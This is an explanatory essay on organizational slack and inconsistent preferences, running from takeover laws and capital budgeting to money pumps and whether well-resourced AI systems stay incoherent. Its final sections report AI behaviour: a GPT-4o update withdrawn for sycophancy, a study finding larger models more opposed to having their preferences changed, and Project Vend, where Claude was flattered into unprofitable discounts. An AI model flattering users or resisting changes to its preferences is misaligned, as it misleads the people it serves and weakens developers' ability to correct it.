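Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. A bidder who bought a large stake without the board's prior approval had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Bidders had often relied on such sales to pay for the takeover. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when they have less to fear from owners.

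Each law applied to companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories were. Two factories in New York could therefore face the same local economy while Delaware's new law protected only one of their parent companies. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared such factories before and after each law, using data from 1976 to 1995.

| Outcome | Change after a law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up about 1% |
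| White-collar wages | Up about 4% |
| Yearly chance that a firm closes or sells a plant | Down about 2 points, from 9% |
| Yearly chance that a plant is new to its firm | Down about 2 points, from 6.5% |
| Return on capital | Down 0.8 points |
| Firm size | No significant change |

Productivity fell too, so the higher wages don't seem to have paid for themselves. Under Jensen's theory, protected managers should build larger companies. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign of that beyond bigger head offices, and concluded that the average manager wants a quiet life. Closing an old plant means layoffs and a confrontation with the union, while opening a new one can upset the balance of power among managers. Managers may pay higher wages to keep peace with workers.

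This resembles Cyert and March's account of managers who use slack to avoid conflict inside the firm, although the study didn't measure conflict. It also suggests that avoiding conflict this way reduces owners' returns. However, the drop in return on capital shrinks to 0.2 points, which is not statistically significant, when the analysis allows economic shocks to affect large and small plants differently. The increase in production wages is also not statistically significant when the comparison includes only states that passed a law at some point. The legal scholars Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan argued in 2016 that these laws should have made little difference because boards could already block hostile bids by other means.

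Actual takeovers don't reliably remove slack either. Hess and Wang, who summarize research on mergers, report that American power plants became about 2 percent more efficient within a few years of changing owners, but that plants in acquired manufacturing firms showed no improvement. According to Equitable Growth's *New research on market power and productivity*, manufacturing mergers raised markups, the gap between prices and costs. A buyer can therefore profit from a merger without making a factory leaner, and the higher prices may leave room for more slack.

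### Why the best budget still contains slack

An owner who wants to eliminate all slack must first find it. Rick Antle and Gary Eppen's *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (1985) explains why headquarters may knowingly leave some in place.

Suppose a manager proposes a project that will bring in 100. It costs either 50 or 70, with equal probability, and only the manager knows which. Headquarters supplies the money, and the manager keeps whatever the project doesn't need, perhaps as extra staff or a nicer office. If headquarters offered to pay whatever cost he reported, he would always say 70. Headquarters can instead set a spending limit in advance, paying that amount if he accepts and nothing if he doesn't.

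| | Headquarters gets if cost is 50 | Headquarters gets if cost is 70 | Average | Average slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 50 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Limit of 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Headquarters knows the cost | 50 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

The limit of 70 is better for headquarters, even though it gives the manager 20 more than he needs whenever the project is cheap. The lower limit would eliminate this slack but rule out the expensive project, which is still worth doing. Funding the expensive version at half size is also worse than the limit of 70, because headquarters then averages 27.5, halfway between the results of the two limits.

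If the expensive version cost 85, the lower limit would be better, since headquarters would average 25 instead of 15. There would be no slack, but headquarters would turn down the expensive version, which could have earned it 15. With more than two possible costs, the best scheme can both leave slack and reject profitable projects. If the cost is equally likely to be 40, 60 or 90, headquarters does best with a limit of 60. The manager gets 20 of slack when the cost is 40, and headquarters turns down a profitable project when it is 90.

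A limit of 60 on a project that brings in 100 means requiring a return of about 67 percent, although the rejected project would have returned 11 percent. Antle and Eppen offered this as an explanation for why companies often require higher returns than they pay for capital. CFA Institute's *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?* (2017) gives another explanation, linking the extra margin to operational constraints. For example, a company might have plenty of money but too few experienced people to run another project.

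Headquarters could try to remove the manager's advantage by auditing every cost, but then he would have less reason to look for cheap projects. *Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design* (Arya, Fellingham and colleagues, 2000) gives an example in which a project brings in 100 and costs 30, 50 or 90. A careful search raises the chance of the lowest cost from 10 to 80 percent, but the manager dislikes the effort as much as losing 10.

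If headquarters learns the exact cost and pays only that, the manager gains nothing from searching carefully, so he doesn't, and headquarters earns 20 on average. Suppose instead that headquarters learns only after production whether the cost was 90 or lower, and pays 90 if it was 90 and 50 if it was lower. A manager who finds a project that costs 30 now keeps 20, which makes a careful search worthwhile. He gets 16 of slack on average, and headquarters earns 46.

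In this example slack is worth its cost, but only because the manager has a fixed salary. A bonus for cheap projects might have the same effect. Changing other assumptions can also change the conclusions about underinvestment. For example, *Project Evaluation and Control in Decentralized Firms* shows that rejecting worthwhile investments need not be the only rational policy when the manager's effort also affects what a project produces. But as long as managers know more than headquarters does, removing all the slack from a budget may cost more than it saves.

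### Competition and survival

Competitors that can make the same product for less can lower their prices until a firm has to find and cut its slack. They can do this without knowing where the slack is.

Leibenstein argued in 1966 that firms had large internal waste, or X-inefficiency, that economists had overlooked. They had estimated that the United States lost well under 1 percent of its national income because monopolies charged too much and sold too little, but those estimates assumed firms were already getting as much output as possible from their workers and machines. One of his examples was two Egyptian oil refineries less than half a mile apart. For years one had nearly twice the labor productivity of the other, until new managers took over the worse refinery and began to make large improvements with the same workers.

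George Stigler replied in 1976 that much of this supposed waste benefits somebody. If workers at the slower refinery had an easier day, they received something of value that the output figures don't measure. Cyert and March would probably have agreed, since easy working conditions can be an excess payment to a coalition member. But customers won't pay extra for those conditions when a competitor sells cheaper oil.

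In 1950, Armen Alchian explained how competition could produce efficient firms even if nobody in them was trying to be efficient. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they chose at random, when only one road had gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road would still be driving, and they might look wise although they had just been lucky. Similarly, firms that happen to make a profit survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

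Alchian's test for survival was positive profit, not maximum profit. A firm that could earn $10 million but spends $4 million of it on slack still passes. A firm that starts with large reserves can also survive for a long time while losing money.

Stephen Nickell (1996) studied about 670 British companies and found that productivity grew faster where firms had more competitors or earned smaller excess profits. Companies with larger market shares had lower productivity. This supports the idea that competition reduces slack, but competition can also raise productivity by pushing firms to adopt new technology.

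James Schmitz (2005) tested this more directly by studying iron ore mines around the Great Lakes, which had faced no foreign competition in their home market for nearly a century. In the early 1980s, Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago for much less. Output per hour of work in the American and Canadian mines had barely changed in the previous decade, but it doubled within a few years. The mines also got over 50 percent more output from the same quantity of materials.

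Schmitz attributed most of the improvement to new work practices. Older rules had limited which workers could do which jobs, so the mines needed more people and equipment stood idle for longer. These rules were a kind of side payment, which the mines could afford as long as steel mills had nowhere cheaper to buy ore. The old practices lasted for decades and then largely disappeared in a few years, roughly as one would expect if competition limits slack.

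Pressure from owners seems to matter less where competition is strong. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller (2010) re-examined the state takeover laws, separating industries by how competitive they were. Firms in less competitive industries became significantly less profitable after a law passed, and their wages and overhead rose. Firms in competitive industries showed no significant change, presumably because competition kept their managers from taking it easy even without the threat of a takeover.

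Competition can also move work from badly run firms to better ones. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2025) reports estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that weaker product-market competition would lower total output by 10 percent and that a ban on mergers would lower GDP by 15 percent. These figures depend on the researchers' model, since nobody has tried such a ban. They also include all the effects of better management, not only its effects on slack.

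### Whether slack lowers performance on average

In 2004, Daniel and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that firms with more slack performed better financially on average. If slack were mostly waste, they should have performed worse. As with innovation, high levels of slack could still be harmful despite the positive average.

Christina Matz Carnes and three colleagues tried to explain the relationship between slack and performance in *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship* (2019), which also combines earlier studies. They thought slack helps a firm partly because it funds moves against competitors, such as price cuts, new products and advertising. The firm's aggressiveness in competing and the variety of its moves accounted for only part of the relationship.

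Suppose one firm has $5 million more in the bank than another and earns $500,000 more a year. If $200,000 of that difference comes from a price cut that only the richer firm could afford, competitive action accounts for two-fifths of the effect. The other $300,000 must come from something else, perhaps fewer emergencies or less conflict between departments. Some of it may also arise only because success creates slack, and combining studies doesn't remove that problem.

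In *Swinging a Double-Edged Sword*, Bradley, Wiklund and Shepherd (2011) studied more than 900 firms over six years and found that slack directly helped them grow. But it also slowed their growth indirectly by making their managers less entrepreneurial, meaning less inclined to look for new opportunities and make do with what they had. A firm with money to spare might therefore cut its prices more boldly but think less about what to sell next.

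### What lean firms give up

Defenders of slack say that removing it makes a firm less flexible. A repair crew shows how quickly this can happen. If jobs arrive at random and vary in length, the simplest mathematical model of a queue gives

average wait = average length of a job × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of time the crew is busy. A crew that is busy 80 percent of the time keeps people waiting for four times the length of a job. At 95 percent, they wait nineteen times as long as a job takes. An accountant who cut the crew's idle time from 20 to 5 percent would see a saving in wages, and might not connect it with a broken machine that waits 19 hours for a one-hour repair.

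Customers who need fast delivery may leave a firm with little spare capacity for one with more, so competition can penalize too little slack as well as too much. A leaner firm looks better run in quiet years, and the harm from having too little slack may not show until a crisis, when cash can help absorb losses.

In *Studies on Slack* (2020), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a planet where animals could evolve eyes in three steps. Each step requires slightly more food, and none helps until all three are complete. Where competition is fierce, animals with one or two of the steps lose out to those with none, so eyes never appear. Where competition is milder, some animals with partial eyes survive long enough for the remaining steps to evolve.

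Suppose a manufacturer needs new software, retrained staff and a redesigned product, each of which costs 1 percent of sales a year and brings in nothing until the others are ready. If its profit margin is 1 percent, it will be losing money by the second step. It could borrow, but a lender may be unable to tell whether the plan is any good. Weak competition can protect the manufacturer while it finishes, but it also protects firms two-thirds of the way through a useless reorganization, which look much the same.

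Alexander uses "slack" to mean freedom from the kind of competition that immediately punishes every small disadvantage. This differs from having more resources than a coalition requires. A small-town newspaper with no rival can have this freedom while short of money, and a rich electronics company may lack it if its competitors are fierce.

Alexander also draws on a 1976 experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade bred groups of flour beetles for small populations. Alexander says the beetles took to eating one another's young instead of limiting their families. A reader who checked the original paper pointed out that this was only one of several outcomes. Some groups did become more cannibalistic, but others developed more slowly or had fewer offspring. The correction doesn't affect the argument about eyes, but it is useful for thinking about firms, because groups under pressure for the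 same result can achieve it in different ways. A division told to cut costs by a tenth might stop two departments from undoing each other's work, or it might just postpone repairs.

### Paying for slack and paying for inconsistency

Bidders, lenders and competitors respond to a firm's results and don't need to check whether its decisions follow a single ranking of goals. Slack and inconsistent decisions can both worsen those results, but their effects are separate.

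Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a year to store and finance spare inventory. This is a cost of slack, which the firm would pay even if everyone there agreed about everything. Now suppose the firm has no spare inventory. Its finance director persuades it to sell $200,000 of stock at a 20 percent discount, and three months later its sales director persuades it to buy the same stock back at full price. Each time this happens, the firm ends up with the stock it started with and loses $40,000 because of its inconsistency.

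If spare inventory would satisfy both directors, removing it saves $100,000 but brings back the reversals. The owners come out $60,000 ahead if there is one reversal a year, but $60,000 behind if there are four. In the second case, they may blame the managers for waste when the problem is that nobody settled the directors' argument.

A firm can afford slack and reversals indefinitely as long as

yearly cost of slack + yearly cost of reversals ≤ yearly profit the firm could make without either

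A firm that could make $500,000 can afford both the inventory and four reversals elsewhere in the business, at a combined cost of $260,000. If a new competitor reduces the $500,000 to $50,000, the firm can no longer afford the inventory or four reversals, but it can still afford one reversal a year. Competition therefore tends to remove expensive inconsistencies and may leave cheap ones.

Owners could insist on changes long before a firm reaches that limit. As Jensen pointed out, competition is often weakest in the businesses that produce the most free cash flow, so in those businesses it is mostly up to the owners to force cuts in slack. A firm can keep slack and unresolved conflicts for decades if it has few competitors and its owners are scattered, powerless or content. A government that owns an airline, for instance, may want the surplus jobs.

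A firm that exceeds the limit can still survive for a while on its savings. If its potential profit falls to $200,000 a year and it keeps spending $260,000 on inventory and reversals, it loses $60,000 a year. With $600,000 in the bank, it can continue for ten years, longer than many chief executives stay in the job.

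## What inconsistent preferences cost an agent with resources to spare

The firm that sold its stock at a discount and bought it back at full price lost money because two of its directors disagreed. One person can lose money in the same way if her preferences go in a circle. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 for each change of contract. After three changes she has her first offer back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

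In a money pump, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 for each swap to something it prefers. Suppose it starts with A and 300 in cash.

| Swap | Gives up | Gets | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 299 |
| 2 | C | B | 298 |
| 3 | B | A | 297 |

The agent regarded every swap as an improvement, but the cycle has cost it 3 and it still has A.

### How long the money lasts

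With 300 in cash and no income, the agent can go through 100 cycles before it runs out. Now suppose it also has an income that leaves it 10 to spare each period. If it goes through two cycles per period, it loses 6 and saves 4, so it can continue indefinitely. If it goes through four, it loses 12, and its cash falls by 2 per period until it runs out after 150 periods. The agent can afford its preferences forever as long as

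cycles per period × loss per cycle ≤ spare income per period

This is the same kind of limit that applied to the firm's reversals, except that the firm also had to pay for its slack.

An agent below the limit may never notice the problem. At two cycles per period its savings still rise by 4, and unless it expected 10, it sees no shortfall and has no reason to look for a cause. It might also be right to leave its preferences alone. Ending the cycles would save it 6 per period, so if working out a consistent ranking took time and effort worth 600, the agent would need 100 periods to break even.

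The two quantities on the left may not be fixed. A richer agent is a more attractive target, so dealers may visit it more often. It may also care less about each unit of money and pay more for a swap. If it pays 1 percent of its wealth per swap instead of 1 unit, 100 cycles reduce its 300 units to about 15. It never runs out, but an agent ten times as rich loses ten times as much per cycle. Having more money then doesn't help, because the agent can maintain its wealth only if that wealth grows faster than the swaps reduce it.

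### Surviving and falling behind

An agent can lose money to its own inconsistency and still get richer every year. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth. One grows at 5 percent per period, and the other would too, but inconsistent choices reduce its growth to 4 percent. After 100 periods the first has about 131.5 times its original wealth and the second about 50.5 times. The second agent's share of their total wealth is

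50.5 ÷ (131.5 + 50.5) = 27.7 percent

After 500 periods its share is below 1 percent, although it has about 330 million times what it started with.

How much this matters depends on what the agent wants. If it wants bread, and bakers can make more at the same cost, it is far better off than at the start. If it wants land, which is in fixed supply, after 100 periods it can afford only a little over half as much as at the start, assuming both agents spend the same share of their wealth on land. The same is true of a controlling stake in a company, or anything else that goes to the highest bidder.

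### What inconsistency costs real shoppers

Nobody can observe a shopper's preferences directly, but her purchases can contradict each other. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives a simple example with two goods, such as apples and oranges.

| | Apple | Orange | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 oranges | $5 | $4 |
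| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 orange | $5 | $4 |

Each week she bought one basket when the other was cheaper, so she seems to prefer each basket to the other. If she had bought them in the opposite order, she would have had the same fruit over the two weeks for $8 instead of $10. A dealer who bought the baskets in that order and sold them to her at the prices she was willing to pay would have made $2.

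*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) proposes measuring an inconsistency by this profit as a share of what the shopper spent. In this case, the money pump index is 2 ÷ 10, or 20 percent.

An older measure, from the economist Sydney Afriat, reflects how much waste one has to allow before the contradiction disappears. Normally a purchase counts as evidence of a preference if the alternative cost no more than the shopper spent. Afriat lowers that limit to a fraction *e* of her spending, and his efficiency index is the highest *e* at which her choices are consistent. Here the other basket cost $4 and she spent $5, so the index is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper would score 1.

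Both measures indicate waste of 20 percent in this example, but they can differ widely. Suppose a bag of apples costs $5 and a bag of oranges $4.95, and the shopper buys apples. The next week apples cost $2.50 and oranges $5, and she buys oranges. Excusing the five cents she wasted in the first week is enough to remove the contradiction, so Afriat's index is 0.99. The money pump index adds both losses and comes to 2.55 ÷ 10, or about 26 percent. Echenique and colleagues show that in an extreme case with three purchases, Afriat's index can indicate no waste while the money pump index is close to 100 percent. The sum is more relevant for an agent with spare income, because the agent has to pay for every loss and not just the smallest.

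They then applied their index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between 1991 and 1993. Of these, 396 made inconsistent choices at least once. The typical inconsistency was small, about 6 percent of food spending, or $12.80 for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213. Few households had a typical inconsistency above 10 percent.

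Even that may exaggerate the problem, because the data recorded shelf prices and some shoppers used coupons. After allowing for errors as large as the usual variation in coupon discounts, Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that every household was perfectly consistent. Their test tends to be lenient, but it rejected consistency for even 5 percent of the violations only when they assumed errors a fifth as large.

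Echenique and colleagues describe the dealer as fictional, so nobody took the $12.80 from these households. The figure is closer to what a household could have saved by buying the same food at different times, which it could hardly have known how to do without knowing next month's prices.

Poorer households had more severe inconsistencies than richer ones, as did older, smaller and less educated households. So in this sample, the people with the least money to spare lost the largest share of their food spending. The study doesn't show why. A shopper who can't afford to stock up when prices are low might look inconsistent even if she knows what she wants.

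Lanier and colleagues point out that some apparent money pumps don't involve a mistake. Suppose a family buys one unit each of two foods when they cost $1 each, and two units of each during a holiday when they cost $2. A dealer who swapped the two purchases would lose $2 the first time and make $4 the second, for a profit of $2. But the family may want more food during the holiday. Lanier and colleagues therefore distinguish pumps in which the dealer loses money at some steps from pumps in which he never does. Only the second kind shows that no single stable ranking of baskets can explain the purchases. Echenique and colleagues counted only this kind, and they looked for seasonal effects but found none.

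Lanier and colleagues also criticize averaging the index over a household's inconsistencies. In one example, a shopper has four inconsistencies, worth 2, 1, 2 and 1, with an average of 1.5. A tiny change in one purchase removes the two small ones, and the average rises to 2 although her choices have become more consistent. They suggest using the most a dealer could extract in total, which is 2 in both cases. This total is also easier to compute. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show in a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* that finding the mean or median is impractical for large datasets.

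### Whether irrational traders survive in markets

Financial markets might seem much harsher on mistakes than grocery stores are, because traders try to profit from each other's errors. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who destabilize prices must on average buy high and sell low, so they lose money. Later economists often took this to mean that irrational traders would disappear from the market.

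Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) found that this depends on the market and on how much traders save. They considered a market in which people can bet on every possible event and total resources are limited. In the simplest version, a trader's long-run fate depends on

ln(discount factor) − error in beliefs

The discount factor is the weight a trader gives to next year's consumption compared with this year's, so patient traders have a higher one. The error measures how far the trader's probabilities are from the true ones. Traders with the highest total survive, and everyone else's share of consumption shrinks toward zero.

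Suppose people bet on a fair coin. One trader knows it is fair and has a discount factor of 0.95, for a total of about −0.051. Another thinks heads has a 60 percent chance and has a discount factor of 0.98. Her error is

0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.020

and her total is about −0.041. She therefore ends up with nearly everything, because she saves enough to make up for her bad bets. If the two were equally patient, she would be the one to disappear. Blume and Easley also showed that when people can't bet on every event, traders with accurate beliefs may lose out even to equally patient ones with inaccurate beliefs.

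Leonid Kogan and three colleagues (2006) studied a market in which traders consume nothing until the end, so the growth of their wealth determines who survives. A trader who is moderately overoptimistic about shares buys more of them than a cautious trader with accurate beliefs. He takes more risk than he realizes but earns a higher average return, and in the long run he can end up with almost all the wealth. Kogan and colleagues also found that irrational traders can still affect prices after their share of wealth has become negligible.

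The traders in both models have mistaken beliefs but consistent preferences, and each does what would be best if those beliefs were true. The models therefore don't show that an agent with cyclic preferences would survive, but they do show that a persistent flaw in decisions need not ruin a trader who saves more or takes more profitable risks, even when others can profit from the flaw.

### Whether anyone could run the pump

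To exploit an agent with cyclic preferences, a dealer has to know about the cycle, be able to supply A, B and C, and have no competitors. If a second dealer offers the same swaps for 0.5, the first has to lower his price, and competition could push it down to what a swap costs to arrange. David Laibson and Leeat Yariv argued in 2007 that competitive markets can protect people with odd preferences in this way. The agent in the first example would still repeat the same trades, but would pay much less than 3 per cycle.

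The agent might also know in advance that it will get three offers: C for A, then B for C, then A for B, each at a price of 1. It can then work backward from the last offer. It would accept that one, so accepting the second would leave it with A and a loss of 3. Stopping at C is better, so it pays 1 for C, which it prefers to A, and refuses the second offer.

Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this version, and describes another, the Upfront Money Pump. The agent has A. The dealer first asks for a payment of 1, in return for which he will make no more offers. If the agent refuses, he offers to swap A for B, and if it refuses that too, he offers to swap A for C. The agent again works backward:

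- It would accept the last offer, because it prefers C to A.
- If it refused B it would therefore end up with C, and it prefers B to C, so it would accept B.
- If it refused to pay, it would therefore end up with B. It prefers A to B by enough to pay 1 for the difference, so it pays.

The agent has paid for something it could have kept for free, and it did so because of its foresight.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) explain in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that earlier money pumps of this kind had a weakness: these pumps assumed that an agent would trust itself to choose rationally later even if it had just done something irrational. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't need this assumption, because the sequence ends as soon as the agent makes the choice that working backward recommends.

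Foresight lowers the agent's loss from 3 to 1 here, but the dealer can offset that by making more offers. If the agent's preferences stay the same when it has a little more or less money, every three extra offers add 1 to what it will pay at the start. Faced with 900 offers, it would hand over all 300 at once. Gustafsson gives a version in which the agent pays more than $1 million. In principle, spare income does not protect the agent from a dealer who can make enough offers, although a real person down to her last few dollars would probably care more about money than about which contract she had.

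The agent could also decide at the outset to refuse every offer and keep to that plan even when it prefers C. It would keep A and pay nothing. Gustafsson thinks this reply runs into problems once someone spells out how such an agent makes decisions. Another reply is that "A after paying for no reason" is a different outcome from "A", and the agent may prefer B to it. Gustafsson answers that without a limit on such distinctions, one could describe any series of choices as consistent.

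Gustafsson's argument doesn't require that any dealer exist. He holds that rationality shouldn't depend on luck, so preferences that would force an agent to pay for nothing in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. He says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. By this standard, an agent with cyclic preferences and a large spare income is irrational even if it never meets a dealer and its preferences never cost it anything. If Gustafsson is right, slack can help an agent absorb losses from incoherent preferences, but it doesn't make those preferences rational.

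### Options that an agent leaves unranked

Preferences can fail to form a single ranking even when they aren't circular. Someone may be unable to compare a job in Paris with a job in Rome. An extra $100 a year for the Paris job often wouldn't make her prefer it, as it would if she were exactly indifferent. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete.

Incomplete preferences seem to allow a money pump as well. Suppose the agent can't compare A with B, or B with A minus 1. It may swap A for B, since it doesn't prefer A, and then swap B for A minus 1, since it doesn't prefer B, and so lose 1. But it doesn't have to make either swap, and it can stop at B, which it doesn't consider worse than A, so a dealer can't count on it to lose anything.

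Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, describes a rule that prevents the loss. The agent looks at all the plans open to it, rules out any that is worse than another, and follows any of the rest. Later, it also rejects any plan that is worse than one it could have followed earlier. An agent that could have kept A will therefore never accept A minus 1, but it may keep A or move to B. Petersen proves that, under fairly general conditions, agents who follow this rule never accept a sure loss, with or without foresight about chance events. One condition is that their preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference, so the rule doesn't help an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

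Petersen and Gustafsson disagree about whether the past should matter. Gustafsson assumes that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get, so an agent choosing between B and A minus 1 may take A minus 1 even if it once had A. Under Petersen's rule, having had A matters. People often consider what they gave up, and doing so here saves money, which is a good reason to doubt Gustafsson's assumption for agents with incomplete preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Petersen among others who doubt that a rational agent needs preferences that fit a single scale.

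A coalition can have incomplete preferences even if each of its members can compare everything. Suppose the firm that sold its stock and bought it back counts one option as better than another only if its sales and finance directors both do. Finance prefers $160,000 in cash to $200,000 of stock and sales prefers the stock, so for the firm neither is better. The directors also disagree about buying the stock back at full price, but both prefer keeping it to selling it and buying it back at a loss of $40,000. Under Petersen's rule, the firm may sell the stock or keep it, but may not sell it and buy it back.

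The firm thus avoids the loss without holding spare inventory or deciding whose goal comes first. But it must remember what it gave up, which may be difficult if the managers who made the sale have left. The rule also favors whoever acts first, because once finance has sold the stock, sales can't get it back at that price. A critical comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* makes a similar point about agents in general, arguing that the rule still lets an agent settle its preferences but makes it do so at the start.

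## Whether well-resourced AI systems can remain incoherent

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable AI system would notice losses from its own inconsistency, even though a shopper can lose a few dollars a month this way without noticing. He expected a system that could change its own program to look for preferences that waste resources, such as circular ones, and repair them before anyone took advantage.

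Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, made a related argument that doesn't require the system to repair itself. He thought that any process strong enough to produce a very capable system would also remove choices that are plainly worse than an easily available alternative. If so, people shouldn't expect to be able to predict inconsistencies in such a system.

Both arguments point toward a standard called expected utility. An agent meets this standard if it acts as though it assigned each outcome a number, multiplied that number by the outcome's probability, and chose the action with the highest total. Cyclic preferences fail this standard, as do some preferences without cycles.

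### What the argument assumes

The argument that capable systems will become coherent depends on four claims:

- An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes accept a loss it could have avoided.
- The agent, or the process that trains it, can detect these losses.
- Removing the cause of a loss costs less than putting up with it.
- Each repair brings the agent closer to maximizing expected utility.

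The philosophers Adam Bales and Elliott Thornley both argued in 2023 that avoiding losses doesn't require maximizing expected utility. Thornley pointed out that the theorems people usually cite show only that an agent that obeys certain rules can be described as maximizing expected utility. They don't show that an agent that breaks the rules will lose anything. For example, an agent that can't rank some of its options can avoid losses by never choosing something worse than what it has already turned down.

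An agent may also break the standard because it has absolute duties. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) imagines Ronnie, who must never kill but isn't obliged to rescue anyone. He is pointing a gun at Amber, and only one of its 100 chambers holds a bullet. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If the bullet is in any other chamber, pulling the trigger will only frighten her.

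If Ronnie knew the first chamber was loaded, his duty would forbid him to pull the trigger, and if he knew a different chamber was loaded, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But when he doesn't know, the risk of killing her is only 1 percent. Under Barrington's rule, a small enough expected violation of duty counts as zero, so Ronnie may pull the trigger to prevent the other deaths. An agent that maximized expected utility would never act this way, because if it would refuse in both cases, it would also refuse when it didn't know which case it was in.

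Barrington argues that well-resourced AI systems would face no pressure from their environment to start maximizing expected value. But his example suggests one possible cost of not doing so. Ronnie would refuse to pull the trigger once he knew which chamber was loaded, so until then he has a reason to pay someone not to tell him. A system with money to spare could afford this, but it would have to pay again each time it met a similar case.

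Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, accepts that inconsistency creates pressure toward coherence but doubts that a system must become coherent. In 2022 she gave the example of an agent that prefers apples to oranges, values oranges and bananas equally, prefers bananas to pears, and prefers pears to apples. Suppose it notices its confusion about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it still prefers apples to oranges and pears to apples.

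Tarsney (2025) doubts that optimization will remove every departure from expected utility, although he assumes expected utility in his own proofs in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent locally but don't fit a single utility function. For instance, a translation program might never need to compare a good translation with a clean river.

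### When resources count as spare

Having more resources makes a loss easier to survive, but that matters only if the system has a use for a limited amount.

Suppose a system earns $10,000 a day and loses $6 to inconsistent choices. If its only goal is to keep a hospital supplied with clean sheets, which costs $2,000 a day, it can ignore the loss. If its goal is to make as many doses of a vaccine as possible, at $1 each, it makes six fewer doses a day than it could, however rich it becomes. A system whose goal has no upper limit has no slack to absorb such losses, because it could use every dollar toward that goal.

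Abundant resources can also make inconsistencies cheaper to fix. In the earlier example, working out a consistent ranking would have cost the agent 600. If most of that cost is computing time and the system has idle computers, the fix might cost almost nothing. A rich system with a limited goal therefore has less need to fix its inconsistencies but can do so more easily. It is unclear which effect is larger, and nobody seems to have measured them.

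### Losing money, retraining and withdrawal

A trader with inconsistent preferences can lose money. An AI system can too, and its developer can also respond to the inconsistency by changing the system or no longer using it.

| Penalty | What brings it on | Whether the system's spare resources help |
|---|---|---|
| Losing resources | Bad trades and reversed decisions | Yes, they cover the loss |
| Being altered in training | Low scores on training tasks | Only if they raise the scores |
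| Being withdrawn or replaced | The developer's judgment | Only if they improve its conduct |

Training adjusts a model toward outputs that score well, however well-resourced the system is. But it penalizes an inconsistency only if the inconsistency lowers the score. Suppose a model advises one user to rent and another, in the same position, to buy. If both users rate the advice highly, the inconsistency does not lower either score, so training does not correct it.

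In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it and restored an earlier version. The company explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that the updated model was too flattering and agreeable. This problem with its conduct doesn't show that the model had incoherent preferences, since a model could flatter people in pursuit of a consistent goal. But OpenAI would have made the same decision even if the model had held money of its own.

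The developer's resources may matter more than the system's own. A rich developer can afford to keep an unprofitable system running or to give up the income from a new model, so its slack could protect an unreliable system or make it easier to withdraw.

A system's own resources protect it mainly against financial losses, though this is an inference rather than a finding. A system that could use its resources to resist its developer would be an exception. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that larger language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, were more opposed to futures in which their preferences had changed. They note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

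### The shopkeeper that kept offering discounts

In 2025, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, an AI testing company, to have a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Anthropic's messaging system. According to *Project Vend* (June 2025), the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800 in roughly a month.

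Customers talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25 percent discount when they made up 99 percent of its customers. The model announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

The model's behavior in the shop looks like that of the firm whose warehouse staff obeyed whichever director had complained most recently. But the model may have consistently tended to please whoever was talking to it, which was bad for the shop. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant contributed to this.

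An independent shop that lost $200 a month would have used up its $1,000 in five months. Anthropic was running the shop as an experiment and could easily cover the loss, so the shopkeeper could go on making the same mistake.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company switched to newer Claude models, provided better tools for tracking stock and customers, and made the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Weeks with a loss mostly disappeared. Anthropic also added a second AI as the shopkeeper's manager. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds and store credits rose, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

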